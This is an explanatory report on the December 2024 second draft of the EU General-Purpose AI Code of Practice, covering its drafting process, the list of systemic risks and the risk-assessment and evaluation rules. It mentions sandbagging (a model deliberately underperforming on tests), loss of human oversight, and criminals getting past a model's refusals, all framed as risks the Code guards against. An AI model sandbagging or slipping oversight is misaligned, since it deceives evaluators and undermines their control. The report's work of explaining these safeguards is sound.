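# The second draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (December 2024): systemic risk assessment and the responses to it

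## How the second draft was written

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that sets out how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks. Thirteen independent experts wrote three drafts and a final version of the Code between October 2024 and July 2025, and around a thousand stakeholders took part in the consultation. The second draft came out on 19 December 2024. More than half of its pages cover the "systemic risks" that a small class of very capable models may pose and what their providers should do about those risks.

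### What the AI Act leaves open

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reprints in full the four underlying legal duties, which Article 55(1) of the AI Act places on providers of models with systemic risk. A provider must evaluate its model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. It must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

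These duties attach to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. Article 51 adds a cruder test, under which a model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

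Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to those high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line of firms that build products on a model. Almost any large social harm affects fundamental rights or society as a whole, but far fewer harms are specific to the most capable models. This contrast came up repeatedly in the later argument over the list of risks.

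None of this specifies which risks a provider should test for, how much testing is enough, or what result should stop a release. Article 56 leaves such detail to a code of practice, including the identification of the "type and nature" of the systemic risks. This is unusual because the AI Act is product-safety legislation and relies heavily on harmonised standards, the operational rules that European standards bodies write, as *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* from the Washington think tank CSIS explains. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), lawmakers added general-purpose AI to the Act late and left its provisions relatively underspecified, and formal standardisation was too slow for the timetable that followed. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, is more critical. It says that in a 36-hour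 negotiation in December 2023, lawmakers weakened most of the binding obligations and moved important safeguards into a voluntary code. Both accounts can be true, and on either one, the people who wrote the Code were left with substantive as well as technical questions.

According to the draft, a provider can follow the Code to demonstrate compliance, but doing so is not conclusive evidence, and the Code may be only an interim measure until harmonised standards exist.

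### The working groups

The thirteen experts served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups (the Chairs). The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, which concern providers of general-purpose models generally. The other three covered only models with systemic risk: Working Group 2 on risk assessment, Working Group 3 on technical mitigation, and Working Group 4 on governance. Matthias Samwald chaired Working Group 2, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. These three wrote the group's drafts. The other members were stakeholders who had signed up by 25 August 2024 and could only comment on the drafts.

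The working groups' topics were not fully separate. Working Group 3 handled the Safety and Security Framework, a provider's standing risk policy, but the steps of risk assessment depend heavily on what that policy contains.

### From the first draft to the second

The AI Office received 427 submissions to a consultation and opened the drafting process on 30 September 2024 with an online plenary of nearly 1,000 attendees. The first draft, published on 14 November, had little detail and many open questions. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave participants two weeks, until noon on 28 November, to submit written comments.

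The working groups began to meet the following Monday. *EU GPAI Code of Practice Meetings*, a notice about one researcher's participation, lists sessions of Working Groups 2 and 4 on 18 and 19 November. It gives Working Group 2's agenda as Measures 6 and 8 to 11 of the draft, which cover the taxonomy of risks and the rules on identifying, analysing and gathering evidence about them. According to the European Commission's notice, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), participants could give spoken feedback, put questions to the Chairs, and answer the Chairs' questions in interactive polls. The plenary, which the Commission had scheduled for 22 November, then heard a summary of the four discussions.

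Written comments went through the AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* feedback form, which allowed one response per organisation. For each measure and sub-measure, the form offered four ratings, from removing the provision entirely to leaving it nearly unchanged, and three text boxes for explaining the rating, suggesting improvements and proposing a performance indicator. Each box held 2,000 characters in the transparency and copyright sections, but most held only 500, about 80 words, in Working Group 2's sections. Respondents could still write a great deal in total, since the form split Working Group 2's text into 26 measures and sub-measures, but there was no obvious place for an argument that needed a full page. They could attach documents, but the copy of the form in ACT | The App Association's *ACT Survey Response GPAI code of practice* (2024) includes a warning to repeat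 anything in an attachment in the main text boxes, so that the relevant Chairs would engage with it.

The Chairs received 354 submissions this way. They also heard from model providers in separate workshops, because providers are the main addressees of the Code, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). On 27 November, a day before the deadline for written submissions, the Chairs presented the first draft to a steering group of the AI Board, through which the 27 Member States advise on the Act. They outlined their work to the full Board on 10 December and to a working group of two European Parliament committees on 11 December.

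The second draft appeared on 19 December, three weeks after the deadline for submissions. Reading them all in that time would have meant reading about 17 a day, including weekends, and the drafters also had to revise the text.

### What can be traced

Little of this process is publicly documented. The Commission has not put minutes, slides or poll results from Working Group 2's November meeting, or from the plenary, on its public pages about the Code. Respondents to the feedback form were promised confidentiality. The AI Office promised all plenary participants high-level minutes of the provider workshops, but sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants never received them. The workshops ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear without attributing it, so the minutes could have shown what was raised but not who raised it. The Commission was more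 open a year later with a different code, on labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) offers the minutes and a participant list for download.

The influence of any single comment on Working Group 2's text therefore mostly has to be inferred. Some participants published their submissions. The trade association ACT released its completed form, and the Dutch organisation ALLAI published its input to Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 as *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024). Campaigners later saw lobby papers from Google and Microsoft. If a published request matches a change in the next draft, the Chairs moved in a direction somebody had asked for, but not necessarily because of that submission. Dozens of the other 353 submissions may have contained the same request, or the opposite one.

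### A new structure and many warnings

The second draft arranged its rules as Commitments, Measures and key performance indicators (KPIs), where the first draft had used Measures, Sub-Measures and KPIs. A Commitment is a general promise by a Signatory, a provider that signs the Code. A Measure is a concrete step towards keeping that promise, and a KPI is something one can count or check to see whether the Signatory took the step. Commitment 4, for example, is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework. Measure 4.1 is to document in that Framework the procedures for keeping the later Commitments. KPI 4.1.1 is the percentage of those Commitments for which the Framework documents procedures.

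The Chairs wanted the lower levels to be hard to game and specific enough that a provider would know how to comply. They also wanted the AI Office to be able to update these levels quickly. These aims are hard to combine because precise indicators go out of date first, and the Chairs acknowledged that they had to find a balance.

The Chairs also added boxes headed "Explanation of changes". In the box at the end of the taxonomy of risks, they explain in a few sentences that they added the considerations behind the list, marked more clearly which risks every Signatory must start from, and clarified that a model's capabilities are not risks in themselves. This is the closest thing to an official account of why the taxonomy changed, but it doesn't cite any submissions or assess any objections.

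In their opening statement, the Chairs called the draft a work in progress and said that, in the short time since the first round of feedback, they had concentrated on clarifications, essential details and proportionality. They described the KPIs as preliminary and warned that a suggestion's appearance in this draft did not guarantee its place in the final Code. Where a passage had not changed, they wrote, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". A participant whose comment had no visible effect therefore could not tell whether the Chairs had rejected it or had not yet addressed it.

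The Chairs wrote the draft on the assumption that there would be few models with systemic risk and few providers of them. They said that if this proved wrong, later drafts might need significant changes, such as more detailed tiers that concentrated on the models with the largest or most severe risks. They were thinking partly of firms that modify someone else's model, whose obligations they believed should extend only to the modification. The assumption has held so far, at least according to the Commission, which still refers to a small number of providers.

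### The January round

The AI Office opened a new survey on the day the second draft appeared, with a deadline of 15 January 2025. Participants had nearly four weeks this time, including Christmas and New Year. The working groups met from 13 to 17 January. Working Group 2 met on the day of the deadline, so participants had only the rest of that day to respond in writing to anything the Chairs said at the meeting. Working Group 4 and the copyright group met after the deadline.

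COMMUNIA (2025), an association that took part in Working Group 1, reports that it had a speaking slot at the group's meeting and that participants sent written comments on their own groups' sections. Workshops for providers followed in the week of 20 January, and a summary plenary on 27 January. The Commission had expected a third draft in the week of 17 February, but it came out on 11 March.

### Complaints about time and access

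Corporate Europe Observatory published the most detailed criticism in April 2025, based on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous. Fifteen US companies, nearly half of those on the reported invitation list, could attend the provider workshops, while some 350 other organisations could not. In the working groups, participants had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool where others could upvote them, and they could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, said participants could react to a speaker only with emojis. Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document they wanted to speak about. The European Writers Council complained to the responsible Commissioner of a "rushed procedure". Short deadlines are hardest on small organisations,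 and many civil society groups had one or two people to follow the entire process.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. This was true by headcount. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which civil society got a place that the AI Act did not require and providers got direct access.

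The Commission rejected the charge of unequal treatment. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, which says providers had workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". The workshops can be defended because providers must carry out the Code, but they were still an extra channel. The Chairs seem to have recognised the gap. With the third draft, they announced plans for additional workshops with civil society and downstream industry, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Van der Geest said that at the civil society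 workshop the organisers told participants to expect only minor changes.

The AI Office had hired a consortium of the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the two campaign groups were also complaining to the European Ombudsman about the consortium's alleged conflicts of interest. Insiders had told the groups that the consortium reviewed or summarised written comments before they reached the drafters. If so, the Chairs may have read some of the 354 submissions only in summary, which is another reason for caution about which submissions influenced them.

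### The Code since then

The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The duties themselves have applied since 2 August 2025. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Code is still the working text in late 2026, and in October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026),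 a study of how providers should interpret one of its Commitments.

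## The list of systemic risks

Working Group 2 first had to decide which risks a provider must look for. The list matters because a provider sets risk tiers (levels of risk, including one it counts as unacceptable) only for the risks it has identified. The list was in Measure 6 of the European Commission's first draft and became Commitment 3 in the second.

Under Measure 6, the Chairs asked participants what criteria make a risk systemic, which risks should be added to the main list first, and how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII). The second draft answers each question, although the Chairs did not label these as answers.

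### From six risks to five

Both drafts have a compulsory list of risks that every Signatory must treat as systemic, and a looser list of other risks. The compulsory list changed as follows.

| First draft, Measure 6 | Second draft, Section 3.2 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Now refers to large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | The same | New note protecting legitimate research |
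| Loss of control | Loss of human oversight | Now includes automated AI research |
| Automated use of models for AI research and development | No separate entry | Now an example under loss of human oversight |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | No mention of disinformation or misinformation |
| Large-scale discrimination | Large-scale, illegal discrimination | Only discrimination from model propensities; no intentional misuse |

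The first draft's entry on persuasion covered disinformation, misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. The Chairs dropped these and kept manipulation specific to high-impact capabilities, with large-scale election interference as an example. CDT Europe, a Brussels organisation that works on human rights in technology policy, had objected to the broad wording. It argued that every political or advertising campaign tries to persuade, and that people's views of what counts as misinformation often depend on their politics, so a provider looking for untruths might suppress legitimate speech. It had also warned that research towards a vaccine can look like research towards a weapon. The second draft moves closer to CDT Europe's position on both points.

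CDT Europe had asked the Chairs to delete "large-scale" and "illegal" from the description of discrimination risk. It argued that "large-scale" might lead providers to neglect small minorities, and that it is unclear how anti-discrimination law applies to these models. The Chairs kept both words from the first draft and narrowed the entry to discrimination that arises from a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. The entry therefore covers a recruitment model that many employers use and that marks down applicants with foreign names unprompted, but not a model that does this because an employer instructed it to.

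The second draft merges loss of control with automated AI research, reflecting a distinction between risks and their causes. *EU AI Act* (2024), a post from Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, had argued that automated research was neither a risk nor a hazard, only something that might make other risks more likely. The second draft describes automated research as a capability that might lead to unpredictable AI development, gives it as an example under loss of human oversight, and adds it to the sources of risk.

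The Chairs applied the distinction to all the sources. They changed "dangerous model capabilities" to "model capabilities" and added that a model with such capabilities does not necessarily pose a systemic risk. Long-horizon planning, for example, is useful to a logistics firm as well as to an attacker. The harm a capability can do depends partly on the tools the model can use, the number of its users and the balance between attackers and defenders. The draft lists these factors separately, as affordances and deployment context. The Chairs also added two propensities, "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the same position would have) and conflict with other AI systems.

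### What makes a risk systemic

The first draft had described risks along eight dimensions, including intent, speed and visibility. Providers could use these to sort risks, but not to decide which ones belonged on the list. On 12 December, a week before the second draft, Brando Benifei reported that the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act wanted a clearer methodology for systemic risk, according to Stieffatre's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*. The group also wanted providers to obtain an independent expert's assessment.

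Section 3.1 of the European Commission's second draft sets out three kinds of criteria. Some repeat the legal definition, such as whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Others concern the nature of the harm, including whether it can happen faster than people can respond, set off further harms or prove irreversible, and whether a few actors can cause a great deal of it. The rest are practical. The risk should be recognised in major international frameworks, model providers should be able to assess it, and at least part of it should have been assessed in existing work.

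The Chairs said they had used these criteria to choose the five compulsory risks. They did not show how each risk scored or how many criteria a risk must meet, so a provider would have had trouble applying the method to an additional risk.

I think the last practical criterion is the most debatable. It keeps the list workable, since a duty to measure something that nobody can measure mostly produces paperwork, but it also favours risks that large developers have already chosen to study. Hugging Face had made this complaint about the first draft. It noted that several large developers had published safety strategies on the same topics and would readily agree to a list built from them, while outsiders would have to work harder to get their concerns included. Work by scientists and others also counts under the criterion, which strengthens the case for listing discrimination, where the research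 is extensive. The case for listing loss of control was weaker by this standard in late 2024, when both Hugging Face and CDT Europe considered it speculative and poorly defined.

### Which risks to add

Participants had proposed many risks for the list. CDT Europe wanted privacy violations and mass surveillance on the compulsory list, citing evidence that models memorise personal data and that larger models memorise significantly more. ALLAI proposed seven risks: job displacement and loss of skills, concentration on a few similar models, environmental impact, unfair competition, providers that become too big to fail, loss of human agency, and broad effects on fundamental rights. Hugging Face worried most about companies deploying immature models at huge scale, which could lead, for example, to AI-written code causing a failure like the global CrowdStrike outage.

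The Chairs made none of these risks compulsory. Many of them appear in Section 3.3, the list of additional risks, which covers infrastructure and reliability, fundamental rights, and any other large-scale harm, for example to public health, economic stability or the environment. The section includes ALLAI's concern about concentration as "single points of failures" and Hugging Face's concern as major accidents and malfunctions. It does not mention unfair competition or job displacement by name. These matches are weak evidence of influence, because the first draft already included privacy, surveillance and major accidents among the risks that Signatories "may identify".

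Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery also went into Section 3.3, as examples of illegal or harmful content. CDT Europe had wanted them on the compulsory list, partly because effective detection has mostly relied on recognising known images, which does little against newly generated ones. The Chairs did not explain why they left them off that list. One reason may be the legal definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Models far less capable than the most advanced ones can produce such images, so the risk is hard to fit within that definition.

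### How binding the additional risks were

Under Section 3.3, Signatories "commit to considering" the additional risks when they look for further systemic risks. The section refers to Commitment 7 for the details, but under Commitment 7 Signatories are only "invited to draw from" the same list.

Suppose that a new model has memorised personal details about millions of people and that users can extract them. Under Section 3.3, the provider has to ask whether this is a systemic risk. Several of the criteria suggest that it is, because the harm affects a fundamental right and nobody can easily recall leaked data. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) points out that the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, one of the international frameworks named in Section 3.1, requires developers to assess privacy risks. The provider might still decide that the risk is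 not systemic, on the ground that less capable models leak data too, but Measure 4.1 would require it to document a procedure for considering the question.

Under Commitment 7 alone, the provider could ignore the privacy entry. If it did identify the privacy risk, it would have to define risk tiers and analyse the risk in the same way as a compulsory one. So the two readings differ on whether the provider must consider the privacy risk, but under either one the provider might not go on to assess it.

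The criteria have the reverse problem, because Section 3.1 only encourages Signatories to use them, while Commitment 7 commits them to doing so. Section 3.4 is again the stricter text on sources of risk, since Signatories "commit to considering" the listed sources there but "may consider" them under Measure 8.1. Measure 8.1 does require Signatories to identify sources of risk, so only the use of this list is optional.

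The stricter readings have better support. Signatories agree in the preamble to interpret every provision as serving the most effective assessment of systemic risks, and an invitation that providers can ignore would do little to serve that purpose. The mismatch was probably accidental, since the Chairs admitted in their opening statement that they had not focused on making the parts fit together. A provider that wanted to do less could still have cited the weaker wording.

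### The responses of early 2025

Under the draft, providers "commit to treating" the compulsory risks as systemic but only "commit to considering" the rest. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, from February 2025, found the practical effect of this difference unclear. It also found the lower place of fundamental rights hard to reconcile with the AI Act, whose definition of systemic risk expressly mentions them. It doubted that companies should decide what threatens fundamental rights or society, especially with so little guidance. The compulsory list still left some of these decisions to companies. MediaLaws illustrated how hard it is to establish manipulation with the Romanian election that was annulled after accusations of a pro-Russian campaign on TikTok. The comparison is imperfect because a provider would mainly be assessing what its model could enable, but the provider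 would still have to decide how much influence counts as harmful.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, asked the Chairs to recognise "violations of fundamental rights at scale" as a systemic risk, as it had on the first draft. This entry would have settled the status of the privacy example, but it is very broad, and providers would still have needed to know which rights to test for and how. CAIDP also counted 30 uses of "are encouraged" in the text and wanted firm requirements instead.

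In its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025), the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, a group of computing professionals, asked the Chairs to remove automated AI research from the list, arguing that faster research should not count as a harm to European science. It also objected to calling long-horizon planning dangerous when businesses use forecasting for low-risk purposes. The committee said that the Chairs had changed nothing in response, which is wrong, because they had removed automated research as a separate risk and cut the word "dangerous" from the heading over long-horizon planning. Automated research remained an example under a compulsory risk, so part of the objection still applied.

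No large provider seems to have published its comments on the list from this round, so the public debate mostly lacks the views of the companies that would have had to apply it.

### Code or guidelines

In a note above the list, the AI Office accepted that the AI Act expects the Code to identify types of systemic risk. But it pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code, so some of the criteria and both lists of risks might belong in AI Office guidelines.

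This legal concern is reasonable because Article 55 binds all providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they sign the Code. If only the Code defined those risks, a Signatory might have to assess discrimination while a competitor with a similar model relied on a narrower interpretation. Guidelines could give both companies the Commission's view. But moving the list would have taken it out of the document that the Chairs and stakeholders were negotiating. The list stayed in the Code.

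### Discrimination leaves the compulsory list

In the third draft, of March 2025, the Chairs cut the compulsory list to four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks for potential consideration, which also listed privacy, CSAM and NCII. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains that providers had to consider these risks where they were reasonably foreseeable, but select them for further assessment only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities. Critics nonetheless called this list optional. The Chairs also made risk tiers compulsory only for the four main risks, whereas the second draft had required them for every risk a provider identified.

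The change drew protests from people who had negotiated the AI Act. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that the negotiators argued, in a letter to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, that large-scale adoption of a model can create systemic risks even without a link to its high-impact capabilities. Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, sent Virkkunen a second letter, which focused on fundamental rights and the protection of children (*Civil society's urgent warning*, 2025).

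The main dispute was over the word "specific" in the legal definition. The Chairs took it to mean that a risk must arise from the capabilities that set the most advanced models apart. CDT replied that this adds a second requirement after a model has already qualified as one with systemic risk, and that the Act's recitals name bias and privacy as examples. The definition's wording favours the Chairs, because "specific to the high-impact capabilities" has to exclude something, but the recitals favour their critics. CDT makes its best argument on the Chairs' own terms, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. Discrimination can qualify if "specific" covers any risk that grows with capability, but probably not if the risk must be absent from weaker models.

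The Chairs also argued that other laws dealt better with the risks they had moved. CDT found large gaps in those laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems do not cover every product built on a model. Even where those rules apply, the firm that builds the product may be unable to fix a bias in the underlying model. This is a strong reply, because often only the model's developer can fix such a bias.

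Another argument was that providers could comply more easily if the Code resembled the safety frameworks many already used. *Civil society's urgent warning* replied that only one of the frameworks the Chairs cited meaningfully addressed human rights and child abuse material. Hugging Face had raised much the same concern about the first draft.

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the same four compulsory risks, now called "specified systemic risks", and did not return discrimination to the list. It still covers automated AI research, both under loss of control, as models "autonomously creating or improving AI models", and among the sources of risk.

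However, the procedure for other risks became firmer. Signatories must compile a list of possible systemic risks from five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights. They "will draw upon" examples that include discrimination, privacy, CSAM and NCII, then analyse the nature and sources of each listed risk before deciding which are systemic. The provider in the privacy example could therefore no longer treat the question as optional. It could still conclude that the risk is not systemic, because a systemic risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

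## The steps and standards for assessing risk

Once a provider knows which risks to look for, it must determine how large each risk is and whether it is acceptable. In the European Commission's second draft, Commitments 7 to 10 divide this work into identification, analysis, evaluation and evidence collection. The Chairs wanted these steps to match existing risk management standards without fixing a process that might not suit general-purpose models.

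### Cyber offence, step by step

Suppose a company is building a model that writes and runs code well. Under Commitment 7, it must include cyber offence, which is on the compulsory list. It must also set risk tiers for cyber offence in its Framework and carry the risk into the next steps.

Measure 4.2 lets the company choose what its tiers measure, such as the model's capabilities, particular harmful scenarios or the expected harm. For cyberattacks, for example, a model in the lowest tier might explain known attacks, one in the next might help a skilled user exploit flaws in ordinary business software, and one in the highest might break into a well-defended power grid with almost no help. The company must mark at least one tier as unacceptable and justify where it set that boundary. Under Measure 4.3, it must also describe safeguards for every tier and their likely limits, or state that none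 exist yet. The Chairs wanted all providers to use one fixed scale where possible but did not supply one, so two companies could put the same model in different tiers.

In the European Commission's first draft, the Chairs called these levels "tiers of severity" and applied them to capabilities, propensities and other sources of risk. They asked participants what the tiers should be, and whether "severity" was confusing when risk means a combination of probability and severity. The second draft renamed them "risk tiers", which addresses the second question but leaves the first open. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee wanted providers to define every tier by both likelihood and severity, as risk managers in cybersecurity do. That would fit the legal definition of risk better, but nobody can estimate the likelihood of a major AI-assisted attack with much confidence, whereas a test can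 show whether a model completes a given break-in. A tier based on capability still involves a judgement about likelihood, which the provider should explain when it justifies the tier.

Under Commitment 8, the company uses risk modelling (also called threat modelling) to work out how the harm could come about. In one pathway, a criminal group gets round the model's refusals, has it find an unknown flaw in hospital software, and then uses it to attack hundreds of hospitals at once. The company can check how easily the refusals fail, whether the model can find such flaws, and whether it can use the tools the attack needs. The company then estimates the level of risk, in numbers or in words. The first draft also required an estimate of the probability of harm through each pathway. Dropping this requirement avoids false precision, but it gives a company that describes risk only in words more room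 to call it "moderate".

Under Commitment 9, the company compares its risk estimate with the tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable, including the risk that remains after safeguards. If the model reaches the highest tier without safeguards and the middle tier with them, the company must include both results in the Safety and Security Model Report, which tells the AI Office how it applied its Framework to that model. Setting the tiers in advance makes it harder to relax them if a model that was expensive to train turns out to be too risky. The company can still revise its Framework, but it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

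Evidence collection comes last in the text, as Commitment 10, although the estimate and the comparison both depend on it. The company can begin with easily gathered evidence from published research, records of past incidents and open benchmarks. It can then move to agentic evaluations, in which the model acts over many steps with tools, and to uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model. Evidence collection should be more thorough when the risk tier is higher and when it is less certain how much risk the model adds.

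### When to assess

Commitment 6 requires risk assessment throughout the model's life. Before the final training run, the company must have a Framework in place, have tested its evaluations, and have evaluators ready to start. In the Framework, the company must estimate when it will reach each higher tier, say how uncertain that estimate is, and describe the signs it expects to see first. For example, it might expect to have a model in the top cyber tier in one to three years, and name a complete break-in on a simulated network as an early sign.

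During training, the company assesses risk at milestones where the model could become significantly more capable. The Chairs give the example of every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). The first draft gave only the four-fold example. If the results suggest that the model could enter a high tier before the next milestone, the company must collect more evidence before it gets there.

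A company carries out the main evaluations before deployment, which includes internal use, so it can't avoid the assessment by giving the model only to its own staff. After deployment, it must reassess the risks at least every six months, and sooner if there is a serious incident or someone discovers a flaw in an important test. It may stop when it withdraws the model from the market, but providers of open-source models must continue appropriate monitoring, presumably because copies remain in use.

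### What counts as a good test

A cyber evaluation can give a reassuring result only because the test is bad. In the first draft, the Chairs called for "best-in-class" evaluations with "high scientific rigour" and asked participants how to judge thoroughness and put rigour into practice. They later said they had made most of their changes to Commitment 10 in response to requests for clearer definitions.

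The second draft replaced "best-in-class" with "state-of-the-art", which Article 55 of the AI Act also uses, and divided rigour into four qualities. The cyber tests in this table are hypothetical.

| Standard | Meaning in the second draft | A test that would pass | A test that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art | Most AI safety researchers would accept the method as one of the best indicators | Realistic break-ins that current models only partly complete | A quiz on which every recent model scores close to 100% |
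| Internal validity | The result is true within the test and does not come from a flawed method | Many runs on exercises that experts wrote after training ended | One run on exercises whose solutions were in the training data |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test | A copy of a real network, with a record of how it differs | A text-only quiz that stands in for an agent with hacking tools |
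| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | A second team reruns the test and gets nearly the same score | A score that depends on prompts nobody recorded |
| Portability | Other researchers can easily set up and use the test | Another laboratory connects its own model through a standard interface | A test that runs only on one company's private software |

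The definition of "state-of-the-art" depends on what most researchers accept, but nobody has surveyed them. A new method may be better than the accepted ones before most researchers know about it, and where all methods are poor, the best of them still qualifies. The Chairs reduced the problem by excluding saturated benchmarks (those on which models already score near the maximum) and any method that the AI Office lists as insufficiently rigorous. Providers must also review their evaluations at least every six months.

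For the most severe risks, the Chairs wanted key results to be reviewed as thoroughly as a paper at a major machine-learning conference. Exploratory work can meet a lower standard if the provider documents this. The ACM committee preferred a set of measures that someone could check regularly, including whether a finding is verifiable and whether the evaluators have competing interests. The four qualities cover much of this list but leave a gap on competing interests. The Chairs required conflict-of-interest policies only from external assessors, although a company that tests its own model also has a reason to want a low score.

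### Getting the full performance out of a model

Measure 10.4 requires elicitation, which means work to bring out everything the model can do. A model that refuses every hacking task scores zero on a hacking test, but this shows little about what it could do for someone who removes the refusals. Evaluators might train the model further on the task, give it tools or use a version without safeguards. The first draft aimed to "fully elicit" capabilities. The second sets a more practical standard, which is to use the best known techniques and match what likely attackers could manage. Providers must also try to prevent sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. For the most severe risks, they should put roughly as much effort into elicitation as into their leading non-safety research projects. They must protect the version of the model this produces more tightly, since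 it may be more dangerous than the one they release.

Elicitation can still miss capabilities, and users may find better techniques after release. Measure 10.10 therefore requires a "considerable" safety margin when providers use test results to decide on safeguards. For example, if a model reaches the top cyber tier by completing a ten-stage break-in, a provider might apply that tier's safeguards once its model completes seven stages. The Chairs gave no method for setting the margin, so a more optimistic provider could wait until its model completes nine.

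The second draft also lets providers test less when a new model closely resembles one they already understand. The first draft mentioned this only as an example, while the second requires the architecture, training, capabilities, tools, deployment and safeguards to match so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect a very similar risk profile. A minor update could qualify, but the same model with new hacking tools could not. One weakness is that providers compare capabilities using general benchmarks, which might not reveal an improvement in hacking alone.

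### What the Chairs narrowed

The first draft required two kinds of test with the model inside a larger AI system. One used a system like those in which people would foreseeably use the model, and the other used one that revealed the model's maximum potential to pose systemic risks. The Chairs dropped the second test, and their notes on the changes to Commitment 10 do not mention the removal. Dropping it is a modest loss for cyber offence, because elicitation must still match what attackers could do. It matters more for loss of human oversight, where there may be no attacker to match and the worst case could be an agent with broad permissions that no company yet plans to sell.

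The Chairs also limited compulsory monitoring after release to risks in the highest tier, and removed a rule that any report to the AI Office had to match the one the company used for its own decision. Some respondents had warned that the rule might lead legal departments to insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The worry is plausible, but without the rule the AI Office cannot be sure it sees the same evidence as the company's managers. The report must still give the reasoning behind the decision.

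Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, needed different treatment because their providers cannot recall copies or see how people use them. In the first draft, the Chairs asked how these providers could monitor their models without major side effects for users. In the second, they suggested searching software repositories and known malware for traces of the model, following public forums and supporting evaluations by the wider community. If a provider cannot get enough information this way, it must use and enforce licences that require deployers to share key evidence about systemic risks. Assessment before release matters more for open-weight models because criminals who download them will ignore the licence.

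### Whole systems and other companies' duties

Microsoft's German subsidiary responded to these provisions in a two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which it filed in the Bundestag's lobby register. According to the Lobbyregister entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), the subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economy ministry on 10 February 2025, nearly four weeks after the deadline for comments.

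Microsoft wanted the Code to cover only what a provider can do with the model itself, and to leave the rest to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not cover every product. It objected to testing the model in every existing and future system that might be relevant to a risk, but Measure 10.5 requires less than that. A provider that plans to build its own product on the model must test for that use where it bears on the risk, but need not test every product that other companies might build. Article 55 also covers risks from the "use" of a model, so the Chairs had a legal basis for looking beyond the model.

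The objection is stronger where a provider only licenses its model. The provider's licence terms must require each licensee to test the model inside a representative system, as rigorously as the provider would, though taking the licensee's resources into account. A small firm that licensed a model for customer support might have to evaluate the model's offensive cyber capabilities without any security staff.

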